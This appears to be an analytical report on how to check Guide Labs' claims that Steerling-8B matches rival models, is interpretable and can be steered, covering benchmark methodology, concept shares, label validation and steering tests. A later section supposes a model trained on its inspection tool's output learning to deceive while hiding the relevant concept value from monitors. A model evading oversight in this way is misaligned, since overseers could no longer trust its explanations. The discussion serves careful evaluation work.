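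Madsen and colleagues write that the rivals' scores, except two of OLMo 2's, come from each model's own report. This seems to be wrong for the LLaMA models. Their scores on all five non-mathematical tests match those in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LLaDA. The LLaDA team had rerun the tests on both LLaMA models. Meta, which developed the LLaMA models, reported 78.6 for LLaMA3 on ARC-Challenge, 25 points higher than the score in the comparison. The reruns are still the better choice if Steerling-8B took ARC-Challenge in the older format, as its score suggests.

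Other researchers have measured similar effects:

- *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that the choice of format moves ARC-Challenge scores by up to 35% and changes the ranking of models. On OpenBookQA, another science test, showing the options together raised Llama 3.1 70B from 48% to 89%.
- Singh changed only the rule that picks out the final answer from a model's text. The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, went from 23.2% to 56.6% although its output was exactly the same.

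Chance errors of one or two points are small compared with the differences that mismatched evaluation setups can cause. Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from most tests that have more than 1,500, because they expect differences in prompt formatting to matter more than the extra precision. A confidence interval doesn't account for differences caused by testing the models with different software. The only good remedy is to run both models through the same evaluation harness with the same settings.

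### Equal performance, or equal for the training cost

Guide Labs has always presented its scores together with how little computing power it used in training. That matters to a developer deciding how to train a model, but not to a customer choosing between finished models, because using less computing power in training does not make Steerling-8B's answers any better. A company that claims equal performance should therefore specify whether it is taking training compute into account or comparing only the finished models.

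An outsider can estimate training compute with the same approximation as before (parameters times training tokens). Nie and colleagues list the tokens for most of the rivals, and Walsh and colleagues give OLMo 2's. The estimates are about 1.3 times Steerling-8B's compute for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, 1.7 for LLaDA, 2.6 for OLMo 2 and 11 for LLaMA3. These rivals did use more compute, but the range is lower than the "2–16×" in the June report.

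Several models that Guide Labs left out are closer to Steerling-8B in compute. The table gives compute in units of 10²² operations, estimated with the same approximation. All the scores except Steerling-8B's come from Walsh and colleagues' tests. The table omits ARC-Challenge because of the format problem.

| Model | Compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber 7B | 5 | 24.7 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 4.8 |
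| Steerling-8B | 6.5 | 46.4 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 10 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 9.2 |
| OLMo 7B 0424 | 10 | 54.3 | 80.1 | 73.6 | 27.7 |
| DCLM 7B | 10 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 46.1 |

DCLM 7B used about 1.5 times as much compute as Steerling-8B and did far better on three of the four tests. OLMo 7B used the same amount as DCLM and did far worse. Results vary so widely at one level of compute that a company can find a rival model to support almost any claim about efficiency. Steerling-8B is somewhere in the middle, which is respectable for a new design.

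None of these comparisons shows how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. To measure that effect, a developer has to change one thing at a time. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept parts and found only a small, fixed effect on how well they predicted text. But the largest of those models used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute, so the result may not hold at Steerling-8B's scale.

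They made another such comparison by repeating a short training run with the steering phases included, and reported that scores on five tests were "essentially unchanged". The average went from 52.0 to 51.9, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1.5 to +1.3. That result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. It is better evidence of equal performance than the comparison with the six rivals, though it rests on only one run with steering and one without.

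### Weak rivals and single runs

LLaMA2, one of the two models that Steerling-8B beats, came out in 2023. Nie and colleagues' table, the apparent source of the LLaMA scores, also includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model. On the six tests for which Qwen2.5 has scores, it averages 71.5 and Steerling-8B averages 47.6. The table has no PIQA score for Qwen2.5 or the other two models that Guide Labs omitted, which may be why Guide Labs left them out. But when OLMo 2 lacked a PIQA score, the team found one in a later report. By June 2026, Qwen2.5 was a common baseline, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a diffusion model that beats it on MMLU and GSM8K.

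A company can also make a strong rival look weak by testing it badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two attempts to check published comparisons. One team examined seven papers on improving models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It failed to find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than other researchers had. Another team examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard methods, and found that 60 had understated how well the standard methods perform.

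These errors can be unintentional. Engineers spend weeks finding prompts that suit their own model, then run the rival once with default settings. Guide Labs took its rivals' scores from other people, but those scores could still come from weak testing. The LLaMA scores appear to come from LLaDA's developers, who had a reason to favour their own model because they were presenting it as better than LLaMA2 and competitive with LLaMA3. Borrowing scores also means comparing results from different test conditions. It is best to rerun each rival and check that it scores at least as well as its developer reported for the same format.

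A single run may also give the wrong winner. Singh compared two methods of compressing a model, both of which use a sample of text for tuning, and repeated the comparison with five random samples for each of eight combinations of model and test. In five of the eight combinations, the method that scored higher changed with the sample.

### Training for the test

If a model has seen the test questions in training, it can remember the answers, and its score no longer measures ability. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it, since most companies keep their training data secret. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding and that OpenAI then used to promote its o3 model. Both organizations kept the funding secret until the release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally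 not to train on the questions. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to find out.

A milder practice is to train on material that closely resembles the test. During Steerling-8B's extra training, its score on GSM8K rose from 14.0 to 44.4. The training data included Dolmino Math, a collection that Walsh and colleagues assembled for OLMo 2. It contains GSM8K's practice questions, which are separate from the test questions. Developers are allowed to use them, but they can raise a score quickly. In trial runs of 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's total training, a mix with 2 billion tokens of Dolmino Math brought the score to 32.8, and one with 5 billion brought it to 44.1.

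Steerling-8B's lead over the older models depends on GSM8K, where it scores 31 points more than LLaMA2 and 27 more than DeepSeek. Over the other six tests, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. The February claim that it outperforms both is therefore correct only when the average includes GSM8K. This may not matter to a customer who wants a model for mathematics, but it would mislead anyone who took the average as a sign of general ability.

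The best check is to test the model on new questions. LLaDA does well on GSM8K, and it kept its advantage when Nie and colleagues tested it on similar problems that it could not have seen. Walsh and colleagues held back some benchmarks until they had finished developing OLMo 2. They want every developer to do the same and to disclose which benchmarks it monitored during training.

### Faulty questions

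Careless measurement usually blurs the differences between models, which helps a company that claims to equal its rivals and hurts one that claims to be better. Suppose two models solve 90% and 80% of the sound tasks in a benchmark, but a quarter of all its tasks are broken and impossible to pass. The models then score 67.5% and 60%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5.

A benchmark could realistically have faults in a quarter of its tasks. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of them, such as wrong answer keys, missing instructions and tests that reject correct solutions. The share of faulty tasks was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose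 by 9.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the ranking of models changed.

The agent makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately fixed 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of them. Only 58% of its findings for those tasks matched one of the fixes. Some of the other findings were probably real faults the maintainers had missed, but the true share of broken tasks may well be lower than 25.7%.

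Developers have reached similar conclusions about particular tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which companies had quoted in announcements for years. OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. The agent had independently flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples. Two models with equal scores on such a benchmark may differ in ability, or only in how much of the benchmark they have memorised.

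### What a parity claim must report

Guide Labs could have stated the result accurately in one sentence by writing that Steerling-8B scores an average of 8.4 points lower than LLaMA3 8B (95% interval 7.3 to 9.4) after using about an eleventh of the training compute. Readers could then decide whether that is competitive.

Singh proposes that the evidence behind such a claim should include a margin, a paired test at that margin, the share of questions on which the models disagree, the number of questions needed and used, and the individual results. Those items deal with chance but not with mismatched software, weak rivals or training for the test. A full report would cover the checklist items that any model claim needs, including who ran each rival's tests and in what question format, and would add the following:

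- Whether the claim concerns finished models or performance for a given amount of training compute, with the calculation if it is the latter.
- The rivals, the reason for choosing each one, and any obvious candidate that the company left out.
- The margin, why a customer should accept it, and the date when the company set it.
- The difference from each rival on each test, as well as the difference in averages.
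- Each model's result on every question, so that outsiders can run a paired comparison.
- The number of training runs behind each score.
- How the company looked for test questions in its training data, and any data it added to raise a particular score.
- Known faults in the tests, and the results without the faulty questions.

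## Checking a claim that a model is interpretable

Guide Labs offers inspection to make up for Steerling-8B's lower benchmark scores, so a customer needs to know whether the inspection works. If the software reports that "hot drinks" added 4 points to the score of "tea", the report could be wrong in two ways. Removing the concept might not lower the score by 4 points, or the variable labelled "hot drinks" might hold something else, such as British English. Madsen and colleagues call avoiding the first error causal faithfulness and avoiding the second semantic faithfulness.

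A model's calculation can be easy to follow without explaining its answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a model that adds up its labelled concepts and one unlabelled number to get its answer. If the unlabelled number already contains the answer, readers can follow the arithmetic without learning why the model gave that answer.

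### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions. Three concern causal faithfulness and two concern semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | What it requires | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output | Read the code, change a variable and see whether the output changes |
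| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Write down the predicted score, make the change and compare |
| Validity | The change leaves the model in a state that it met in training | Compare the altered values with those on ordinary text |
| Interpretation | The label describes what the variable holds | Show people what the variable does, without its label |
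| Coverage | The explained part makes up a large enough share of the output | Measure the share, then switch off the rest |

All five tests need the model's weights, so outsiders can run them on Steerling-8B but not on the leading closed models.

The definition doesn't specify how large a prediction's error may be or how much of the output the explanation must cover. Unless a developer sets both numbers in advance, nobody can show that a model fails the conditions.

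### Why the sum is always exact

Removing a concept from Steerling-8B's sum lowers a token's score by exactly that concept's contribution. This looks like perfect agreement, but part of it follows from how the company defines the residual. Let *h* be the model's last internal signal, *k* the part that the labelled concepts supply and *u* the part that the unlabelled ones supply. The residual ε is whatever remains:

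$$\varepsilon = h - k - u \quad\Rightarrow\quad k + u + \varepsilon = h$$

The three parts add up to the original signal whatever *k* and *u* contain. If someone replaced the concepts with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference, and the sum would still be exact. Anyone could split an ordinary model's signal in the same way. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful or that they make up much of the signal.

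The sum also covers only the last step for one token. Steerling-8B gradually fills in a block of 64 blanks, and each word affects the ones it writes next, so removing a concept may change later words by changing an earlier one. To explain a whole passage, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions to the words already written, which leaves out this effect. A tester could remove the top-ranked concept, let the model write the passage again, and check whether the text changes more than it does after removing a random concept that was also active.

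Even in the simple case of scoring the words in a prompt, the scores need testing. Madsen and colleagues define a word's influence as the effect of blanking it out, but the scores they display come from integrated gradients, a method that moves from the blank to the word in small steps and adds up the estimated effect of each step. They write that the model trained on the states along this path, but that seems true only of the two ends, because the training text contained words and blanks, not mixtures of the two. An outsider can check the displayed scores by blanking out each word and measuring the actual effect.

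Removing a single concept, which means setting it to zero, is probably a valid change. Since the extra training, the model uses only the 32 strongest labelled concepts at each position and the rest are zero, so zero is an ordinary value for any labelled concept.

### The 84% figure

Guide Labs' main evidence for coverage is that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts. With *K*, *U* and *R* for the total contributions of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual to one token's score, the formula is

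$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|K| + |U|}{|K| + |U| + |R|}$$

The company averages this over held-out text. Madsen and colleagues report 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after the extra training, and 89.3% for the version that follows instructions.

The formula pools labelled and unlabelled concepts. In this invented example, the model chooses the first token over the second:

| Token | Labelled | Unlabelled | Residual | Score | Share from all concepts | Share from labelled concepts |
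|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 85% | 12% |
| Runner-up | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 97% | 16% |

A company could announce a figure of 85% for the chosen token even if labelled concepts supply only 12%. The labelled share for Steerling-8B could be this low or much higher. Madsen and colleagues report only the pooled figure in their tables of interpretability results, and no labelled-only share seems to have been published. Anyone with the weights could calculate it without retraining the model.

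The example also shows that the residual can decide the outcome even when concepts supply most of each score. Concepts supplied 85% of the chosen token's score and 97% of the runner-up's, but without the residual the runner-up would have won by 3.6 to 3.5. The unlabelled concepts added 3.0 to both scores, which counts towards the published share but has no effect on the choice. A better measure would break down the gap between the two scores by source.

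The company also trained directly for a high pooled share. It trained the unlabelled part to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts left over, which shrinks the residual, so the share could be high even if the labelled concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues use the same measure, with three others, to argue that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow. A larger model could score higher on this measure just by getting better at copying its own signal into the unlabelled part.

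Whether pooling is fair depends on whether people can understand the unlabelled concepts. Nobody tied these concepts to a human meaning in training, so Debot and Marra would count them as a side channel, a route by which information gets around the labelled concepts. Guide Labs takes the opposite view in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). The company lists the tokens that each unlabelled concept favours most and names the concept after them. In its comparison of the two groups, most labelled concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's internal numbers, and most unlabelled ones scored around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model rated both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness.

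The post makes a reasonable case that many unlabelled concepts have a recognisable theme. But the company named them after training, and Madsen and colleagues criticise other researchers' methods for relying on concepts found that way, because such concepts may not mean anything to people. The shares for labelled and unlabelled concepts should appear separately.

### Removing the residual

Guide Labs could have reported 100% by training Steerling-8B without a residual. With *R* at zero, the formula's numerator and denominator are equal whatever the concepts contain. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a small comparison but kept the residual because removing it lowered the model's capability too much.

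The likely reason is that the concepts cannot represent all the information in the model's internal signal. Steerling-8B's signal has 4,096 numbers at each position, while the company built all 101,000 or so unlabelled concepts from only 256 basic directions. Without a residual, a model loses any information that does not fit into the concepts.

Removing the residual from a finished model, unlike training a model without one, measures how much that model relies on it. Guide Labs reported that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the large loss from training without a residual. During training, the company randomly blanked out some of the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model learned to work with part of the residual missing. Many benchmarks also require only ranking a few answers, which a model may still do correctly after losing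 a good deal of detail.

If the effect really is small, a company could use the residual in training and then release the model without it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier text classifier whose developers did this. Guide Labs kept the residual, so customers need the benchmark scores both with and without it.

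Debot and Marra offer a measure that is easier to interpret than a share of the score. They run a model normally, then again with the side channel disabled, and count how often the answer stays the same:

$$\text{independence score} = \frac{\text{inputs with the same answer in both runs}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Debot and Marra disable the side channel by replacing its values with ones that do not depend on the input, such as values drawn from its overall distribution in the training data. For Steerling-8B, a tester would do this twice, once disabling only the residual and once disabling the unlabelled concepts as well. The second test would measure how often the labelled concepts alone lead to the same token as the full model. About 1,000 inputs would give a usable estimate. Debot and Marra put the margin of error for that many inputs at 2 percentage points, but their formula gives about 4.

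In the experiments, models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the side channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the labelled concepts contained all the information needed. Penalizing use of the side channel greatly reduced this dependence. In one model that judged whether a face looked young, accuracy was about 85% with or without the penalty. These were small image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models, but they show that a model can have good labelled concepts and make little use of them.

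A model may also need the side channel because a weighted sum of concepts can't express some rules. For example, if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can express that, so the model has to store "the first but not the second" somewhere else. Steerling-8B's last step is also a sum, and some of its unlabelled concepts may be combinations of labelled ones.

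### Do people recognise the labels?

A language model wrote the labels in Atlas, the company's labelling system, and a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of texts. Madsen and colleagues tested for this with people. For each concept they made a list of words that are unusually common in passages tagged with it, using the ratio

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

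Here *P(w | c)* is how common the word *w* is in passages tagged with concept *c*, and *P(w)* is how common it is overall. If "kettle" were 100 times as common in passages tagged "hot drinks" as in all text, its lift would be 100.

In the first round, nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts without the labels. They named each concept and rated whether the words formed a recognisable one. They rated the list recognisable in 55% of 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. They were unanimous on whether a list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

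In the second round, which covered 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the same list. They did not know where the names came from.

| Name | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Label of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
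| Deliberately vague name | 1.62 |

Including wrong names is a good design choice because it shows that the annotators did not approve everything plausible. The Atlas label beat a human name in 62% of paired comparisons (95% interval 58% to 66%). But the 34 concepts make up only about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues don't explain how they chose them from the original 100. They acknowledge that the study does not validate each concept individually.

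A more serious limitation is that the word lists came from the tagged text, not from Steerling-8B, so the ratings would have been the same if the model's weights had been random. The study is good evidence that Atlas names groups of text sensibly, but not that its labels fit the variables inside the model, which the interpretation condition requires.

Guide Labs' post on unlabelled concepts includes a game that could become a more direct test. Readers match five labels with five lists, each showing the tokens that one concept promotes most. Random guessing gets one match right on average. The game would test the model's own variables if the company drew the concepts at random, included similar ones and published people's scores.

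### Model-judged scores

Madsen and colleagues do test the variables, but they use a language model as the judge. They give the judge a concept's label, its description and the tokens the concept favours most, and it rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 means that many tokens are off-topic, and 4 means that there is only minor noise. The average over a random sample of labelled concepts was 3.73 after the main run, 3.77 after the extra training and 3.81 for the instruction-following version.

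An average can hide many bad labels. If 69% of the concepts scored 5 and the other 31% scored 1, the average would be almost the same, at 3.76. The judge is also given the label along with the tokens, which makes a match easier to find, and the published scores include no control like the wrong names in the human study. A tester could measure how a worthless label scores by giving the judge labels from other concepts.

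Madsen and colleagues point out that they did not train the model to match labels with tokens, so a good score would be more convincing. This is true of the main run, but in the extra training they rewarded the model for favouring a concept's typical words whenever they injected that concept, so the later scores are less independent of the training.

Looking at the tokens a concept favours tests its effect on the output. A label should also describe when the concept becomes active, and Guide Labs' evidence for that is the AUC of 96.2%. Most concepts are rare, so even a detector with a high AUC can produce many false alarms. If the detection scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC can catch about 90% of the passages that contain a concept while wrongly flagging about 10% of the others. For a concept present in 10 of 10,000 passages, that means 9 correct detections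 and about 1,000 false alarms. Customers therefore need to know how often a concept is present when the software lists it.

The AUC also depends on the reference labels. The team's other detection measure uses labels from Atlas, and if the AUC does too, it measures how well Steerling-8B reproduces another program's labels. A language model rated the labels Atlas assigned to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, roughly "moderately present". Human ratings in similar checks were about 0.4 points higher. A few hundred passages labelled by people would be a better reference.

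### Hidden information in a concept

A label can be correct but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender, a problem researchers call concept leakage. The software would correctly measure how much the variable changed the output, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sports.

Moreau and colleagues measure it by comparing a model's value for a concept with the true label. Let *c* be the true label, ĉ the model's value and *y* the answer that the model has to predict:

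$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*H(y)* is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the label or value removes. If the true label removes 20% of the uncertainty and the model's value removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3, and the extra 30% must come from something other than the concept.

Leakage can't be detected from a model's accuracy. Moreau and colleagues' first news classifier was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a similar model without a concept layer, but its concepts leaked. Leakage was significantly higher in the concepts it detected poorly, so poor detection is a reason to check for hidden information.

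An outsider could test Steerling-8B by collecting passages that people agree are about sports and checking whether the strength of the "sports" variable still predicts the gender of the people mentioned. Passages about men might contain more sport, so the tester should compare passages about men and women that people rate as equally about sports.

During the main training run, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept values with the Atlas labels, partly to prevent leakage. It phased this out in the extra training, because the finished model has to work without labels. That made leakage possible again, and the team's four interpretability measures don't directly test for it.

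The nearest measure is the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, where lower is better. It was 1.55 after the extra training but rose to 2.86 in the instruction-following version. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations, but they have no firm explanation for the increase. So a claim about the base model's concepts may not hold for the instruction-following version.

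### Random controls

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. If the explanations look equally good, they cannot be explaining what the trained model learned. Julius Adebayo, now Guide Labs' chief executive, helped establish this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some methods still produced nearly the same highlights.

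In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders, which split a trained model's internal signal into features that researchers then try to name. Madsen and colleagues report that random versions did as well as fully trained ones on two standard measures, one for the information the features contain and one for the effect of editing them. Retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start also produced different features.

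Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomised the concepts instead. They studied image classifiers that first estimate a set of concepts and then use only those to choose an answer. With strings of random letters as concepts, or terms from Roman law, the classifiers still reached over 85% accuracy on 100 kinds of object. Their concept layer and final layer were both weighted sums, and two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one:

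$$W_{\text{final}}\,W_{\text{concept}}\,f(x) = W f(x)$$

The classifier could therefore learn the best single sum and ignore what the concepts meant. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step between the image and the concepts, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Steerling-8B already has such a step, so it doesn't have this fault, but it can still bypass the labels through the residual and the unlabelled concepts.

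Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov's result to criticize other researchers' methods, but their main results include no random control for Steerling-8B. The most informative control would be a small version trained on shuffled labels, so that a passage about cooking might be labeled "tax law". If its benchmark scores and pooled concept share matched those of a version trained on correct labels, neither measure would be evidence that the labels matter. The team trained dozens of small models for other comparisons, so it could train a few more for this one.

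An interpretability claim also needs a baseline. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for concept detection and steering, but Madsen and colleagues used its method only for steering and measured interpretability with their own four measures. An outsider could fit a sparse autoencoder to the last internal signal of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, allow it 160 active features (as many as Steerling-8B uses) and apply the same contribution formula. If the ordinary model also reached about 85%, that figure would not be a reason to prefer Steerling-8B.

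### Does training produce only the appearance?

After Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the company had trained the model to look interpretable. The reader called this "the Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the output it was trained toward while making its decisions through computation the tool doesn't detect. The reader suggested that Steerling-8B's concepts might have no causal effect on its decisions.

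The additive structure rules out the strongest version of this objection, because a concept listed as contributing 4 points does change the token's score by 4 points. When a model writes an explanation of itself, the factors it names may not have affected its output in the way it describes.

But the structure does not rule out a weaker version. The concept layer comes after all the model's main layers, so much of the computation that determines the output may already be done. If the model gives bad investment advice, the list might correctly show "finance" and "formal tone" without revealing why the advice was bad. The reason could also lie in the unlabelled part, and the pooled share would still look good.

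The risk that a model's concept values are misleading depends on what its training rewarded. Guide Labs mostly trained the model to recognise topics in text, which does little to encourage disguise. That could change, since Madsen and colleagues propose rewarding future models based on which concepts they use. A model penalised for using a "deception" concept might learn to deceive while keeping that concept's value at zero. Anyone who offers interpretability as evidence of safety should therefore disclose whether concept values affected the model's rewards.

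### What an interpretability claim must report

Besides the items that any model claim needs, the report should include:

- What the company means by "interpretable", with the allowed prediction error and the minimum coverage, both set in advance.
- Which part of the calculation the explanation covers.
- The labelled, unlabelled and residual shares separately, for token scores and for the gap between the chosen token and the runner-up.
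- Benchmark scores and the share of unchanged answers with the residual disabled, and again with the unlabelled concepts disabled too, including how the testers disabled them.
- Predicted and observed effects of removing concepts, with random concepts for comparison.
- How many labels people checked, how the company chose them, whether the evidence came from the model's own variables, and how many labels failed.
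- How often a concept is present when the software lists it, judged by people.
- Tests for hidden information, especially about sensitive traits such as gender.
- Results for random weights, for shuffled labels and for an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder.
- Which of the reported measures the company also used as training targets.

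## Checking a claim that a model can be steered

A variable that detects a concept well may be useless for controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods of detecting concepts in a model's internal signal and of steering with them. One of the simplest, a classifier called a linear probe, detected concepts with an AUC of 0.94, almost the best result in the study, but came second to last at steering. Guide Labs' AUC of 96.2% for Steerling-8B is therefore no evidence that users can suppress or amplify the model's concepts, and that claim has to be tested separately.

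### Adding a direction

Setting a concept to zero in Steerling-8B's final sum changes only the last step of the calculation. The main steering method that Madsen and colleagues describe starts earlier, in the model's 32 layers, the successive stages that build up the internal signal. For each concept *c* the model has learned a list of 4,096 numbers, *K_c*. Researchers call such a list a direction, because adding it to the signal moves the signal towards the concept. Let *h* be the signal at position *t* after layer *l*, and *L* the layer where steering starts. At every position that is still blank, the software does this:

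$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c \quad \text{for } l \ge L, \qquad e_c = \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}$$

Dividing by ‖*K_c*‖ gives every direction the same length, so the strength γ alone sets the size of the push. A negative γ pushes the text away from the concept.

The same strength affects some concepts more than others, so the team calculates γ for each concept separately:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y \,(e_c \cdot W_y)}$$

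Here *e_c · W_y* is the number of points that one unit of the direction adds to the score of token *y*, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If one unit of "hot drinks" adds at most 0.5 points to any token and the target is 5, the strength is 10.

To suppress a concept, the team also lowers the scores of the tokens the concept favours. The final method does not change the scores of the tokens it disfavours, because subtracting the concept's whole contribution would raise them. When the team tried full subtraction with a concept about publishing, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose.

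Guide Labs' public software offers another method, which replaces a concept's value in the final sum with a number the user picks. A company that calls its model steerable has to say which method it means, because testing one method provides little evidence about the others.

### Four measurements

A tester first has to measure the effect on the target, for example how often the text is about hot drinks with and without steering. The tester also has to measure the loss of text quality, because a model that writes "tea tea tea" still counts as on topic, and check whether steering has side effects on other behaviour, such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests. Finally, the tester needs to compare steering with two alternatives. One is asking for the topic in the prompt, which takes less work and needs no access to the model's internals. The other is adding a random direction of the same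 length, which shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

AxBench covers the first two measurements and the comparison with prompting. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts and gave two models ten ordinary instructions for each. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

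$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall, so a method can't make up for gibberish by staying on topic.

| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a common low-cost method) | 0.615 |
| Best steering method (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average signals with and without the concept | 0.239 |
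| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had no reason to make steering look bad. ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting in one of two tests on the smaller model. On the larger model, prompting improved to about 1.07, and ReFT-r1 did not improve as much.

With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as strength increased. The choice of strength therefore has a large effect on the result. Wu and colleagues chose it using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) used a laxer rule, taking the highest score at any strength for each question. This inflates the result for the same reason that publishing only the best of ten model versions does. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that even choosing a strength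 fairly for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to that choice.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the case against sparse autoencoders. They relabelled the features using posts that people had tagged by topic, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several topics the features then steered about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That is a fair point about the method's scientific interest, but prompting is still the relevant comparison for a customer who only wants text about a topic such as baseball.

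### Guide Labs' own tests

Two days after the February announcement, Nguyen published the examples and the test on 100 concepts. In June, Madsen and colleagues reported a test on 72 randomly chosen concepts, this time including prompting. Both tests used a language model as the judge and calculated the overall score as the harmonic mean of the concept and quality scores.

| Test | Condition | Concept | Quality | Overall |
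|---|---|---|---|---|
| February post | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February post | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| June report, after 1.2 trillion tokens | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| June report, after 1.2 trillion tokens | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| June report, after 1.2 trillion tokens | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| June report, after the extra training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

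Steering clearly has an effect, since the concepts hardly ever appear without it. But the February average is much less impressive than the post's examples of adding a concept, which were all successes. In the June test, the judge scored the concept's presence as 0, 1 or 2, with 1 meaning weak or indirect evidence. If the February scale was the same, an average of 0.783 means that at least 22% of the steered texts showed no trace of the concept.

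Nguyen also called prompting "often unreliable" without testing it. When the company did test it, prompting scored better overall than steering. Steering put more of the concept into the text, but the quality was far lower. The team also used basic prompts, which only put the concept's label and description in front of the text, while Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction. The model was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint about unfairness hardly applies.

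Madsen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this under the heading "The model does not respond to steering". They also disclosed that about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength. They say the model could not respond to an added direction because none had been added during training. They seem to have known about the problem before the February release, because the released model had already been through the extra training they designed partly to fix it. The prompting figure itself may be more recent, but customers waited almost four months for it.

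The extra training included four short phases in which the team added concept directions and rewarded the model for responding. Steering then scored 1.148, just below the 1.156 for prompting, but the two scores come from different versions of the model. The results table for the later version has no prompting score, and prompting had probably improved too. In a trial run, ten billion tokens of ordinary training without steering phases raised the steering score from 1.020 to 1.088. With the phases included, the score rose to 1.189 instead. So roughly 40% of the gain came from the model getting better in general, which should help prompting as well. The team gives no new figure for the concepts that never became active.

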